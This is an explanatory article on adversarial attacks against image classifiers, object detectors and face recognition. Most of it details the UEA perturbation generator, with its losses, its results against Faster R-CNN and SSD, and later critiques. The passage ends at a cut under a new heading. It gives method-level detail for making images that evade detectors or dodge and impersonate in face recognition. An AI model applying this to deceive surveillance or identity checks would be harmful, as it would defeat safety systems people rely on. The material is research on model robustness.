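# Generators trained to fool object detectors and face recognition systems

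## How a network is trained to produce adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still sees the same content. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and output one label from a fixed list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing in 2013 that a change too small for people to notice could make a network pick the wrong label. Surveys, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), often reprint an example in which a faint layer of what looks like coloured static makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although a person still clearly sees a panda.

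An attacker can compute adversarial noise separately for each picture, or train another neural network, called a perturbation generator, to alter any picture it is given. Researchers have built perturbation generators to fool photo classifiers, object detectors and face recognition systems.

### Budgets, surrogates and victims

The perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ is the difference between the altered image $x'$ and the original image $x$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. Most papers apply this limit to each color value of each pixel. Computers usually store a pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 means that no value may change by more than 16. A value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 144. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the $L_\infty$ norm is the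 size of the largest change to any value. Some papers instead limit the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change.

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for this work, has 1,000 categories, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels.

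An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can therefore compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access doesn't have them. The attacker then usually makes adversarial examples against a surrogate model, whose parameters are available, and tries them on the victim model, the one the attacker wants to fool. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method is worrying in practice because it needs no interaction with the victim model during the attack.

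It works only if the examples carry over, a property that researchers call transferability. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a condition on two models, a surrogate $f_s$ and a victim $f_t$. For an image with correct label $y$,

$$\arg\max_i f_t^i(x') \neq y \quad \text{given that} \quad \arg\max_i f_s^i(x') \neq y.$$

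Here $f^i$ is the score a model gives to label $i$, so the line means that the victim's top label is wrong, given that the surrogate's top label is wrong.

### One image at a time

Ordinary training computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, would change with each of the network's weights, and then nudges the weights to lower it. The same calculation can run one step further back and give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Leave the weights alone, push the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and the network does worse on that image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

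$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which determines whether to raise or lower the pixel's value, and changes every pixel by the full budget at once. This takes a single backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest possible perturbation.

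A single step also assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, which it often doesn't. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that it stays inside the budget. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running memory $g$ of earlier directions:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),$$

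where $\mu$ sets how much of the old direction survives each step.

Wang and colleagues ran all of these on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate classifier and ten steps for the iterative versions. The numbers are the percentage of altered images that each model mislabelled. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a rather different design.

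| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but cuts it by a third to nearly a half on other models. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the perturbation relies on quirks of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Adding momentum recovers some of the lost success. Even so, a near-perfect success rate on the surrogate is weak evidence that an attack will work on any other model, and this also applies to attacks produced by generators.

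### Paying the cost once

All the attacks above start from scratch with every new picture. A generator moves the work to the front. The attacker trains a network $G$ with weights $\theta$ on many images, and afterwards each new image needs one forward pass and no gradients. Most of the published generators are variations on one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ L_{\text{attack}}\big(f(x')\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{close}}(x', x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{real}}(x') \Big], \qquad x' = x + G_\theta(x).$$

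In each training step, $G$ takes a batch of ordinary images and outputs a perturbation for each. The altered images then pass through the surrogate $f$, and the attack loss measures how far the surrogate's output is from what the attacker wants. Gradients flow back through $f$ into $G$, but only $G$'s weights change. The attacker no longer needs $f$ once training ends.

Designs differ most in their attack loss. A targeted attack on a classifier can use the ordinary training loss with the target label in place of the true one. UEA, a generator that attacks object detectors, adds a term that disturbs the surrogate's internal features. A generator trained on paintings uses a "relativistic" loss, which compares the surrogate's outputs on the altered and original images.

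The closeness term $L_{\text{close}}$ keeps the picture recognisable by penalising large changes, but it doesn't rule them out. To enforce a strict limit, the attacker can drop this term and rescale or clip the perturbation to the budget. The realism term $L_{\text{real}}$ is optional.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, published an early version of this method, with a soft penalty and no realism term. They compared it to artistic style transfer, where Gatys and colleagues had made photographs look like paintings by optimising the pixels of each picture, and Ulyanov and colleagues then trained a network to approximate the result in one pass. Baluja and Fischer likewise trained a network to produce adversarial examples in one pass. To define the attack loss, they took the classifier's scores for the original image, raised the target label's score to 1.5 times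 the previous maximum, and rescaled the scores to sum to one. They then trained the generator to make the classifier output these new scores. If the classifier's ranking for a handwritten 3 began "3, 8, 5" and the target was 7, the ranking for the altered image should begin "7, 3, 8, 5". Keeping the rest of the order intact reduces the pressure on the generator to distort the image.

The trade-off between the terms was clear on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With one generator design, lowering the closeness weight $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 61.8% to 89.2% but made the digits visibly worse. The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. A generator that succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it trained against succeeded between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on four others. The rate was 15.7% on one that differed from the training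 classifier only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two that Baluja and Fischer left out, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

The soft penalty has an obvious weakness, which Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out: it puts no fixed bound on the change, so some altered images may be easy to spot. Their system, GAP, enforces the budget directly. It multiplies the generator's output by

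$$\min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|G_\theta(x)\|}\right),$$

adds the result to the image, clips the sum to valid pixel values, and only then feeds it to the surrogate. The untargeted loss is $-\log H(f(x'), y)$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly the output fits the correct label. As the fit gets worse, the loss falls.

When GAP could change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, it changed the label that VGG-16 predicted for 80.8% of ImageNet validation images and the label that Inception-v3 predicted for 98.3%. Making a targeted perturbation against Inception-v3 took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time.

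Poursaeed and colleagues also fed the generator a fixed block of random noise instead of a photograph, which yields a single universal perturbation that can be added to any picture. They then tested whether perturbations trained against one network, under an $L_2$ budget, also fool others. The perturbation trained against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 93.9% of images, the closely related VGG-19 on 89.6%, and the more distant ResNet-152 on 52.2%. The perturbation trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%. Poursaeed and colleagues report that training against both VGG networks together improves transfer, but on ResNet-152, the one model left out of that training, the rate was 54.1%, about two points higher than with VGG-16 alone.

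### Adding a discriminator

The realism term comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced in 2014 for a different purpose: making new images that look like the ones in a training set. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. They train against each other on a single score:

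$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In practice the updates alternate. The discriminator first trains to tell a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. Then the generator changes its weights so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. If training worked perfectly, the generated images would follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ would output ½ for every image. Early in training, though, $D$ can reject the crude fakes with such confidence that the formula gives $G$ almost no gradient, so people usually train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

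Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, suggests that the discriminator can also be seen as a teacher, since the generator learns how to improve from the discriminator's gradients. A disadvantage, according to the same tutorial, is that training requires finding the equilibrium of a game, which is harder than minimising one function.

The word "adversarial" in GAN refers to the contest between its two networks. An ordinary GAN has nothing to do with adversarial examples, though Goodfellow and colleagues noted in the original GAN paper that people already confused the two.

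Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, then did combine the two. Their system, AdvGAN, starts from a real image instead of noise, and its loss is the general recipe with every term present:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

The last term is zero until the perturbation exceeds a size $c$ that the user picks. The GAN term trains a discriminator to tell altered images from originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural.

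On MNIST, with the perturbation size held equal, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with a plain size penalty similar to Baluja and Fischer's. It is a bit surprising that the discriminator, which is meant to make the images realistic, also made the attack stronger. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator to their fooling loss. The two experiments differ in nearly everything (digits versus photographs, a perturbation for each image versus one pattern for all), so they don't really contradict each other, but a discriminator can't be assumed to help.

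The speed comparison in the AdvGAN paper favours the generator because it excludes the generator's training time. Once trained, the generator needed less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a full per-image optimisation.

To attack a black-box victim model, Xiao and colleagues trained a local imitation of it from its outputs and attacked the imitation. Against a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack worked on 10.3% of images when they built the imitation only once, and on 78.5% when they kept querying the victim with fresh adversarial examples and updating the imitation. The higher rate depends on being able to query the victim throughout training, which pure transfer attacks don't require.

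Whether generators transfer better than per-image attacks depends on which methods are compared. Wang and colleagues tested seven newer generators on eight ordinary classifiers and five defended systems. The generators' average success rates ranged from about 43% to 75%. In the same review, the per-image method MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%, while the best per-image method averaged 91.2%. Generators do reliably reduce the computation needed to produce each image.

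### What counts as a success

Two common measures in this literature are the fooling rate and the attack success rate (ASR). The fooling rate is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes after the perturbation. If the label changes for 800 of 1,000 photographs, the fooling rate is 80%. The ASR is the percentage of altered images that achieve the attack's goal on a given model. If the goal is to have images classified as zebras and 300 of 1,000 altered images get that label, the ASR is 30%.

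For untargeted attacks on classifiers, the two are close but not identical. Wang and colleagues count every altered image with a wrong label, so in principle a photograph the victim already misread can count as a success even if the perturbation did nothing. Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" differently, as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If 80 of 100 altered images fool the surrogate, and 40 of those 80 but no others fool the victim, the rate is 50% by their definition and 40% as a share of all images. Checking the denominator is therefore useful before comparing two papers.

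### How object detectors work

An object detector outputs a list of boxes showing where objects are in an image, each with a label and a confidence score. The standard designs start with a backbone, often an image classifier such as VGG-16 or ResNet with its final layers removed. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers where each cell describes a patch of the image.

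Faster R-CNN is the classic two-stage detector. In the first stage, a small network slides over the feature map and, at each position, scores boxes of several preset shapes for whether they contain an object. The highest-scoring boxes, called proposals, go on to the second stage. For each proposal, this stage takes the part of the feature map under the box, picks a class for it (or "background") and adjusts the box's edges.

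One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict classes and box positions for the whole image at once, directly from the feature maps. They are faster because they skip the proposal step. SSD uses feature maps of several resolutions, with coarse maps to detect large objects and fine maps to detect small ones. The original YOLO used a single coarse grid. Both usually finish by discarding boxes that overlap a more confident box for the same object.

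Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors are more vulnerable than classifiers because they have to get both the class and the location right. The argument has some merit, but detectors also score many overlapping boxes, which makes them harder to fool. An attack that hides a car from nearly all of these boxes fails if one still detects it. The backbone is a more promising target, because corrupting its feature maps gives bad input to the rest of the detector, whether it has one stage or two.

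The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box enough, which commonly means that the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. Accepting less confident detections finds more real objects but also lets in more false detections. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A detector with an average precision of 80% on dogs and 60% on cars has an mAP of 70% over the two. The attacker tries to lower mAP, and an attack that takes it from 70% to 5% leaves the detector close to useless.

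### How face recognition works

A face recognition system can't pick from a fixed list of labels, because most of the people it will meet were not in its training data. Instead the model turns each face into an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers, and training arranges things so that photographs of one person get similar vectors. Before that step, software normally rotates and crops the face to a standard template (face alignment). To compare two faces with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the system computes their cosine similarity,

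$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. If the result exceeds the verification threshold, the system declares a match.

The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches as the same person. If 10 of 10,000 such pairs pass, the FAR is 0.1%. Choosing a stricter threshold lowers the FAR but also rejects more correct matches.

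An attacker can alter a photograph of a face for dodging or impersonation. Dodging makes the face fail to match its owner. For example, if the threshold for a match is 0.3, two photographs of Anna might score 0.7 before one is altered and 0.2 afterward. Impersonation makes the face match a chosen other person, called the target identity, as when Anna's altered photograph scores 0.4 against a photograph of Ben.

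Dodging and impersonation both use the same training recipe with a new attack loss. The generator minimises the cosine similarity between the altered face and the original for dodging, and maximises the similarity to the target for impersonation. The closeness term changes more, because lipstick changes pixel values by far more than the usual limit of 16. Generators that add makeup therefore rely on discriminators and similar terms to keep the face believable. For the same altered images, a stricter match threshold raises the measured success rate of dodging and lowers that of impersonation.

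## UEA: one generator against two kinds of object detector

Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) is a perturbation generator that alters photographs and video frames so that object detectors miss or mislabel what is in them. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) trains it against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and then tests the altered images on SSD, a one-stage detector not used in training. "Unified" refers to fooling both kinds of detector with the same image, and "efficient" to making that image in one forward pass. The peer-reviewed version (2019) keeps the same method and settings.

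### Dense Adversary Generation

UEA was designed to replace Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack on detectors and on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced DAG in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. DAG runs a separate optimisation for each image, like the iterative attacks on classifiers, and despite its name it uses no trained generator.

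DAG attacks all the proposals in Faster R-CNN at once. It assigns each proposal $t_n$ a wrong label $l'_n$ in place of its correct label $l_n$. It does this by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so every dog in a photograph might become a sofa and every car a boat. It then changes the pixels to lower

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f_{l_n}(x', t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x', t_n) \big],$$

where $f_c(x', t_n)$ is the raw score that the detector gives class $c$ on that proposal. If a box around a dog scores 9 for "dog" and 2 for "sofa", it adds 7 to the loss. If the scores later become 3 and 8, it adds −5.

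In each iteration, DAG finds the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly and computes the gradient for those proposals only. It rescales the gradient so that the largest change to any color value is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, then adds it to the image. DAG stops when no correctly classified proposals remain, or after 150 iterations (200 for segmentation).

However, once the pixels change, the first stage of Faster R-CNN may propose different boxes, which the second stage may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked far more boxes than the detector normally keeps. Faster R-CNN usually discards a proposal if its overlap with a higher-scoring one exceeds 70%. They raised that limit to 90%, which increased the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000 per image. With boxes packed so densely, any new proposal is likely to lie within a few pixels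 of one that DAG has already made the detector misclassify.

DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.14% to 5.92% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes. The perturbations were small, and their arrangement mattered much more than their size. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of these perturbations before adding them to the images, mAP was 68.68%, almost the same as with no attack.

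DAG's first drawback is its running time. Wei and colleagues write that it often needs 150 to 200 iterations per image, a figure from the introduction of the DAG paper. Xie and colleagues measured much lower averages for detectors, about 41 iterations for the VGG-16 version and 47 for one with a smaller backbone called ZFNet. The number varies a lot from image to image. DAG took 1, 41, 81 and 133 iterations in four examples that Wei and colleagues show. Even 41 iterations require 41 forward and backward passes through the detector, which is slow for a single photograph and much worse for video.

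The other drawback is weak transfer. Perturbations made against the ZFNet version of Faster R-CNN lowered the VGG-16 version's score only from 69.14% to 66.01%. They transferred better between two VGG-16 versions that differed only in training data, lowering the second version's score from 72.07% to 48.05%. Xie and colleagues also found that perturbations made against a VGG-16 segmentation network lowered a VGG-16 detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33%. Transfer therefore seemed to depend more on the backbone than on the task.

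DAG attacks region proposals, which SSD does not use, so an attacker using DAG can only make images against Faster R-CNN and hope they also fool SSD.

### A generator against a face detector

A few months before UEA, Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a generator against a Faster R-CNN face detector. A face detector locates faces without identifying anyone, so the attack succeeds if the detector mistakes every face for background.

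Their loss has two terms:

$$L_G = \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; Z_{\text{face}}(x'_i) - Z_{\text{background}}(x'_i)\big).$$

The first keeps the altered image close to the original. The second penalizes only the proposals $i$ whose raw score $Z$ for "face" is higher than their score for "background". The paper prints these two scores in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the generator when the detector finds a face. During training, Bose and Aarabi counted only proposals that the detector scored as at least 70% likely to be faces, because the many low-confidence boxes gave the generator a poor training signal.

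They trained on one photograph at a time, taking several gradient steps on each and sometimes continuing until the loss stopped improving. This resembles DAG, except that the steps change the generator's weights, which remain useful for later photographs.

Bose and Aarabi tested the attack on 600 faces from 300-W, a set of indoor and outdoor face photographs. At a confidence threshold of 70%, the detector found 597 faces in the original images and 3 in the altered ones. When the threshold was lowered to 50%, it found only 5 more. Compressing the altered images as JPEGs at a typical quality setting of 75 raised the share of detected faces from 0.5% to about 5%, so the attack still works fairly well after compression. Altering 1,000 images took 1.21 seconds, compared with 2.21 seconds for the one-step method FGSM and more than 6,300 seconds for a strong attack that optimises each image separately.

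Bose and Aarabi tested the images only on the detector that the generator had trained against, so their results don't show whether the attack transfers to other detectors.

Wei and colleagues list this attack among the optimisation methods that UEA improves on, but like UEA, it needs only one forward pass per image. A generator had therefore already fooled an object detector before UEA. The new claim for UEA is that its images also fool a different kind of detector.

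### Four losses

UEA takes the designs of its generator and discriminator from AdvGAN, the attack on classifiers by Xiao and colleagues. Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone is the surrogate. Here $G(x)$ stands for the whole altered image $x'$, not just the perturbation, and the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\, L_{2} + L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{feature}}.$$

The GAN loss works as in AdvGAN, pushing the generator towards changes that look natural.

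The similarity loss, $L_2 = \mathbb{E}_x \|x - G(x)\|_2$, is a closeness term without a fixed limit.

The class loss is DAG's formula from above, averaged over the training images. UEA applies this loss only to proposals that score at least 0.7, whereas DAG deliberately attacks thousands of boxes, including many with low scores.

The class loss uses the proposals and class scores of Faster R-CNN, which SSD doesn't have. To affect both detectors, Wei and colleagues added a loss that acts earlier, on the feature maps of the backbone:

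$$L_{\text{feature}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{m} \lambda_m \big\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2.$$

$X_m$ is the feature map that VGG-16 produces for the altered image at layer $m$. $R_m$ is a map of random numbers that Wei and colleagues chose before training and kept fixed. $A_m$ is an attention weight for each position, and $\circ$ means multiplying two grids cell by cell. Lowering this loss pulls $X_m$ towards $R_m$, so the later parts of the detector receive something close to noise where the object should be.

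Suppose one cell of the feature map is 5 and the matching cell of the random map is 1. With an attention weight of 0.425, the weighted difference is 0.425 × 4 = 1.7. With a weight of 0, the weighted difference is 0, so it does not train the generator to disturb that cell.

Wei and colleagues apply the feature loss at two layers of VGG-16: after conv3-3, the seventh of its 13 convolutional layers, and after conv4-2, the ninth. The layers have weights $\lambda_m$ of 0.0001 and 0.0002, respectively. The feature loss can still matter alongside the class loss, which has a weight of 1, because a feature map contains so many values that the total difference can be very large.

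### The attention weight

A generator that scrambled the features of the whole image would waste effort on sky and walls. The attention weight directs it towards places where Faster R-CNN expects objects. For each pixel, Wei and colleagues add up the scores of all proposals that cover it and divide by the total number of proposals $N$:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n \,:\, t_n \text{ covers } p} s_n,$$

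where $s_n$ is the score of proposal $t_n$.

If an image has four proposals and a pixel on a dog's head lies inside two of them, which score 0.9 and 0.8, the pixel's weight is (0.9 + 0.8)/4 = 0.425. A pixel in the sky that lies inside none has a weight of 0. Wei and colleagues then resize this grid of weights to match each feature map. In practice, they keep the 300 highest-scoring proposals, so $N$ is 300.

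Because the sum is divided by the total number of proposals, not just those that cover the pixel, an object covered by many boxes gets a high weight. If 150 of the 300 proposals cover a bus and each scores 0.9, the weight there is 0.45. If only 6 proposals with the same score cover a distant pedestrian, the weight is 0.018. The feature loss therefore acts much more strongly on the bus than on the pedestrian, although the class loss still acts on confident proposals around the pedestrian.

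The feature maps come from the backbone, but the attention weight also makes training depend on the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, so an attacker with only an SSD couldn't train UEA in this form.

### Results on photographs

Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and reached their best weights after six passes through them. They then altered the 4,952 test images with UEA and with DAG, and ran both detectors on the results. The SSD version, SSD300, takes images of 300 by 300 pixels. This is the mAP of each detector, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time needed to alter one image:

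| Images | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |

On Faster R-CNN, the surrogate, the two attacks are equally strong. On SSD300, DAG costs the detector 0.04 and UEA costs it 0.48, twelve times as much. SSD300 still finds some objects, however, so the transfer is far from complete. (Wei and colleagues call the drop in mAP a "fooling rate", which has a different meaning for classifiers.)

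In five example photographs from Wei and colleagues, Faster R-CNN detects nothing after UEA. SSD300 detects nothing in three of them and reports wrong objects in the other two. Wei and colleagues also found that UEA had clearly disturbed the feature maps from the fourth block of VGG-16. Their explanation is that the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN can no longer find usable regions in these maps, while SSD predicts wrong boxes from them or none at all.

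The generator is about 930 times as fast as DAG by these figures, which exclude the time spent training it. According to *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022), training UEA on a few thousand images takes several days. If it takes three days, DAG could alter about 28,000 images in the same time, assuming comparable hardware. For a few hundred photographs, an attacker who only needs to fool Faster R-CNN would do better to use DAG. The generator saves time on large collections, and particularly on video, where 28,000 frames last less than 20 minutes.

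### Video

Video detectors often save time by running an image detector only on selected key frames and carrying the boxes over to the frames in between. Wei and colleagues attacked a simpler system that runs the detector on every frame. They argue that an attack that defeats this system will also defeat the faster ones, since both rely on the same image detectors. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

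UEA was also tested on video, using Faster R-CNN and SSD300 detectors trained on ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 object categories. UEA altered the frames of 138 test clips, which reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 and that of SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. SSD300 lost 88% of its accuracy on video, compared with 71% on photographs. One possible reason is that both detectors had trained on the same clips, whereas in the photograph test SSD300 had also trained on images from PASCAL VOC 2012 that Faster R-CNN hadn't seen. The experiment includes no results for DAG.

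UEA's speed on video is less clear than its speed on photographs. Wei and colleagues write that it could alter 100 frames in one second, based on 0.01 seconds per image. Their table of video results gives 0.3 seconds per frame, and they don't explain the difference. At 25 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.04 seconds, so UEA could alter live video at the faster speed but not at the slower one. Either speed is practical for recorded video. A ten-second clip has 250 frames, which would take UEA between 2.5 and 75 seconds and DAG about 39 minutes.

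### What the feature loss adds

UEA differs from DAG in using a trained generator and in attacking the backbone's features. To separate the effects of these two differences, Wei and colleagues trained another version of the generator with the class loss but without the feature loss. They compared it with the full version on each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes.

On Faster R-CNN, the attack performed about equally well with the class loss alone and with the feature loss added. On SSD300, the class loss alone had a limited effect, and adding the feature loss made the attack considerably stronger. So training a generator doesn't by itself produce an attack that transfers well to SSD300.

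Wei and colleagues did not test the feature loss without the class loss, so we can't tell whether the class loss contributes anything once the features are scrambled. They also didn't remove the attention weight or the discriminator to measure their effects. The improvement could simply come from larger perturbations. Nothing in the training fixes their size, so adding another attack loss may have led the generator to make bigger changes, which tend to transfer better. A comparison at equal size could have ruled this out.

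### The size of the changes

Wei and colleagues judged how visible the changes were by looking at a few example images. They found UEA's changes "always imperceptible", whereas DAG's became obvious on images that took many iterations.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, measured the changes and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran UEA, DAG and two other per-image attacks, RAP and TOG, against a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, then tested the same altered images on SSD300. RAP attacks the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN. TOG, their own attack, takes ten gradient steps that raise the detector's whole training loss. SSIM (structural similarity) measures how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. The table gives mAP in percent and the largest change converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

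| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Largest change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 76.1 | – | – |
| TOG | 2.6 | 75.8 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.6 | 75.2 | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.8 | 75.8 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.1 | 47.1 | 87 | 0.652 |

UEA's largest pixel change was about 87, more than five times the common limit of 16 and about fourteen times DAG's. Its images were also the least similar to the originals by a wide margin. Chow and colleagues found that UEA altered about 96% of the pixels, compared with about 49% for DAG, although Wei and colleagues had expected the attention weight to make the changes less visible by limiting how many pixels they affect.

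Changes this large are possible because UEA restrains them only with a soft penalty in its loss, and the paper describes no hard limit. AdvGAN uses a soft penalty too, but in their tests on small color photographs, Xiao and colleagues also limited the change in each color value to 8.

Wei and colleagues had compared UEA only with DAG. Chow and colleagues compared four attacks and confirm that UEA transfers best. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022) found the same in a separate experiment with the same four attacks. The effect was smaller in the retest, where SSD300 lost 29 percentage points, compared with 48 in the original paper. UEA was also the weakest of the four on Faster R-CNN itself, which Chow and colleagues attribute to enlarging its 300-pixel output for a detector that takes 600-pixel images.

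They attribute UEA's better transfer to its large distortion. If they are right, the feature loss may contribute less to transfer than Wei and colleagues think. Cilloni and colleagues report a much smaller difference in visibility, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28 for UEA and 31 for DAG, where higher values mean a cleaner image. These ratios correspond to typical pixel changes of about 10 and 7 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their accuracy figures for the two attacks match those in the UEA paper, so they probably didn't rerun either one.

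Liang, Wei and Cao, who also worked on UEA, give some evidence against the distortion explanation in *Generate More Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Object Detection* (2021). They found that destroying the features too thoroughly makes the perturbation visible without improving transfer. Their revised attack stops disturbing the features at a set point and cancels some of the noise, and its generator trains four to six times as fast. According to the figures in Cilloni and colleagues, it leaves SSD300 at 0.16, slightly lower than UEA's 0.20, with a cleaner image. So larger changes aren't always better within this family of attacks. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Chow and colleagues ran the direct test, which would be to clip UEA and DAG to the same budget and compare them on SSD300.

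### The shared backbone

Wei and colleagues write that UEA can in theory attack a large class of detectors, because most detectors have a backbone. But both detectors in their tests, Faster R-CNN and SSD300, use VGG-16, so they differ mainly in how they turn features into boxes. Their backbones don't have identical weights, because the detectors were trained separately, but detectors commonly start from a VGG-16 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The tests therefore show that UEA transfers from one detection method to another, but not whether it works across backbones.

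Attacks don't always transfer between detectors that share a backbone. In tests by Chow and colleagues, TOG nearly disabled Faster R-CNN but lowered SSD300's score by only 0.3 points, although both detectors use VGG-16. An attack on one detector's final outputs can evidently succeed without changing the features in a way that affects another detector. This supports Wei and colleagues' decision to attack the features directly.

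Yet Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, got strong transfer without a feature loss between detectors with the same backbone. They altered 1,000 road photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative per-image attack, using 40 steps and a budget of 16/255. Images made against a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the mAP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, from 28.7 to 2.2. Images made against RetinaNet lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 0.34.

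Differences between the two experiments may explain why these results are so far from the 0.3-point drop from TOG. Chen and colleagues allowed changes twice as large and took four times as many steps. Chow and colleagues also had to shrink the altered images from 600 to 300 pixels for SSD300, which may have damaged the perturbation. The newer result weakens the case that an attack needs a feature loss to transfer from a two-stage to a one-stage detector, because it shows that an ordinary per-image attack can transfer when the detectors share a backbone and the budget is 16/255.

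The same images had much less effect on a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone, whose mAP fell from 31.8 to 17.0. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) likewise describes UEA and other attacks built for convolutional detectors as substantially less effective on transformer-based ones.

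## Detectors with other backbones, input sizes and designs

An attacker often doesn't know the victim detector's backbone, input size or detection algorithm. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) classifies transfer across these differences as cross-backbone, cross-resolution and cross-model, respectively. UEA's test on SSD300 was cross-model, but the two detectors shared a backbone.

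### Two objections to UEA

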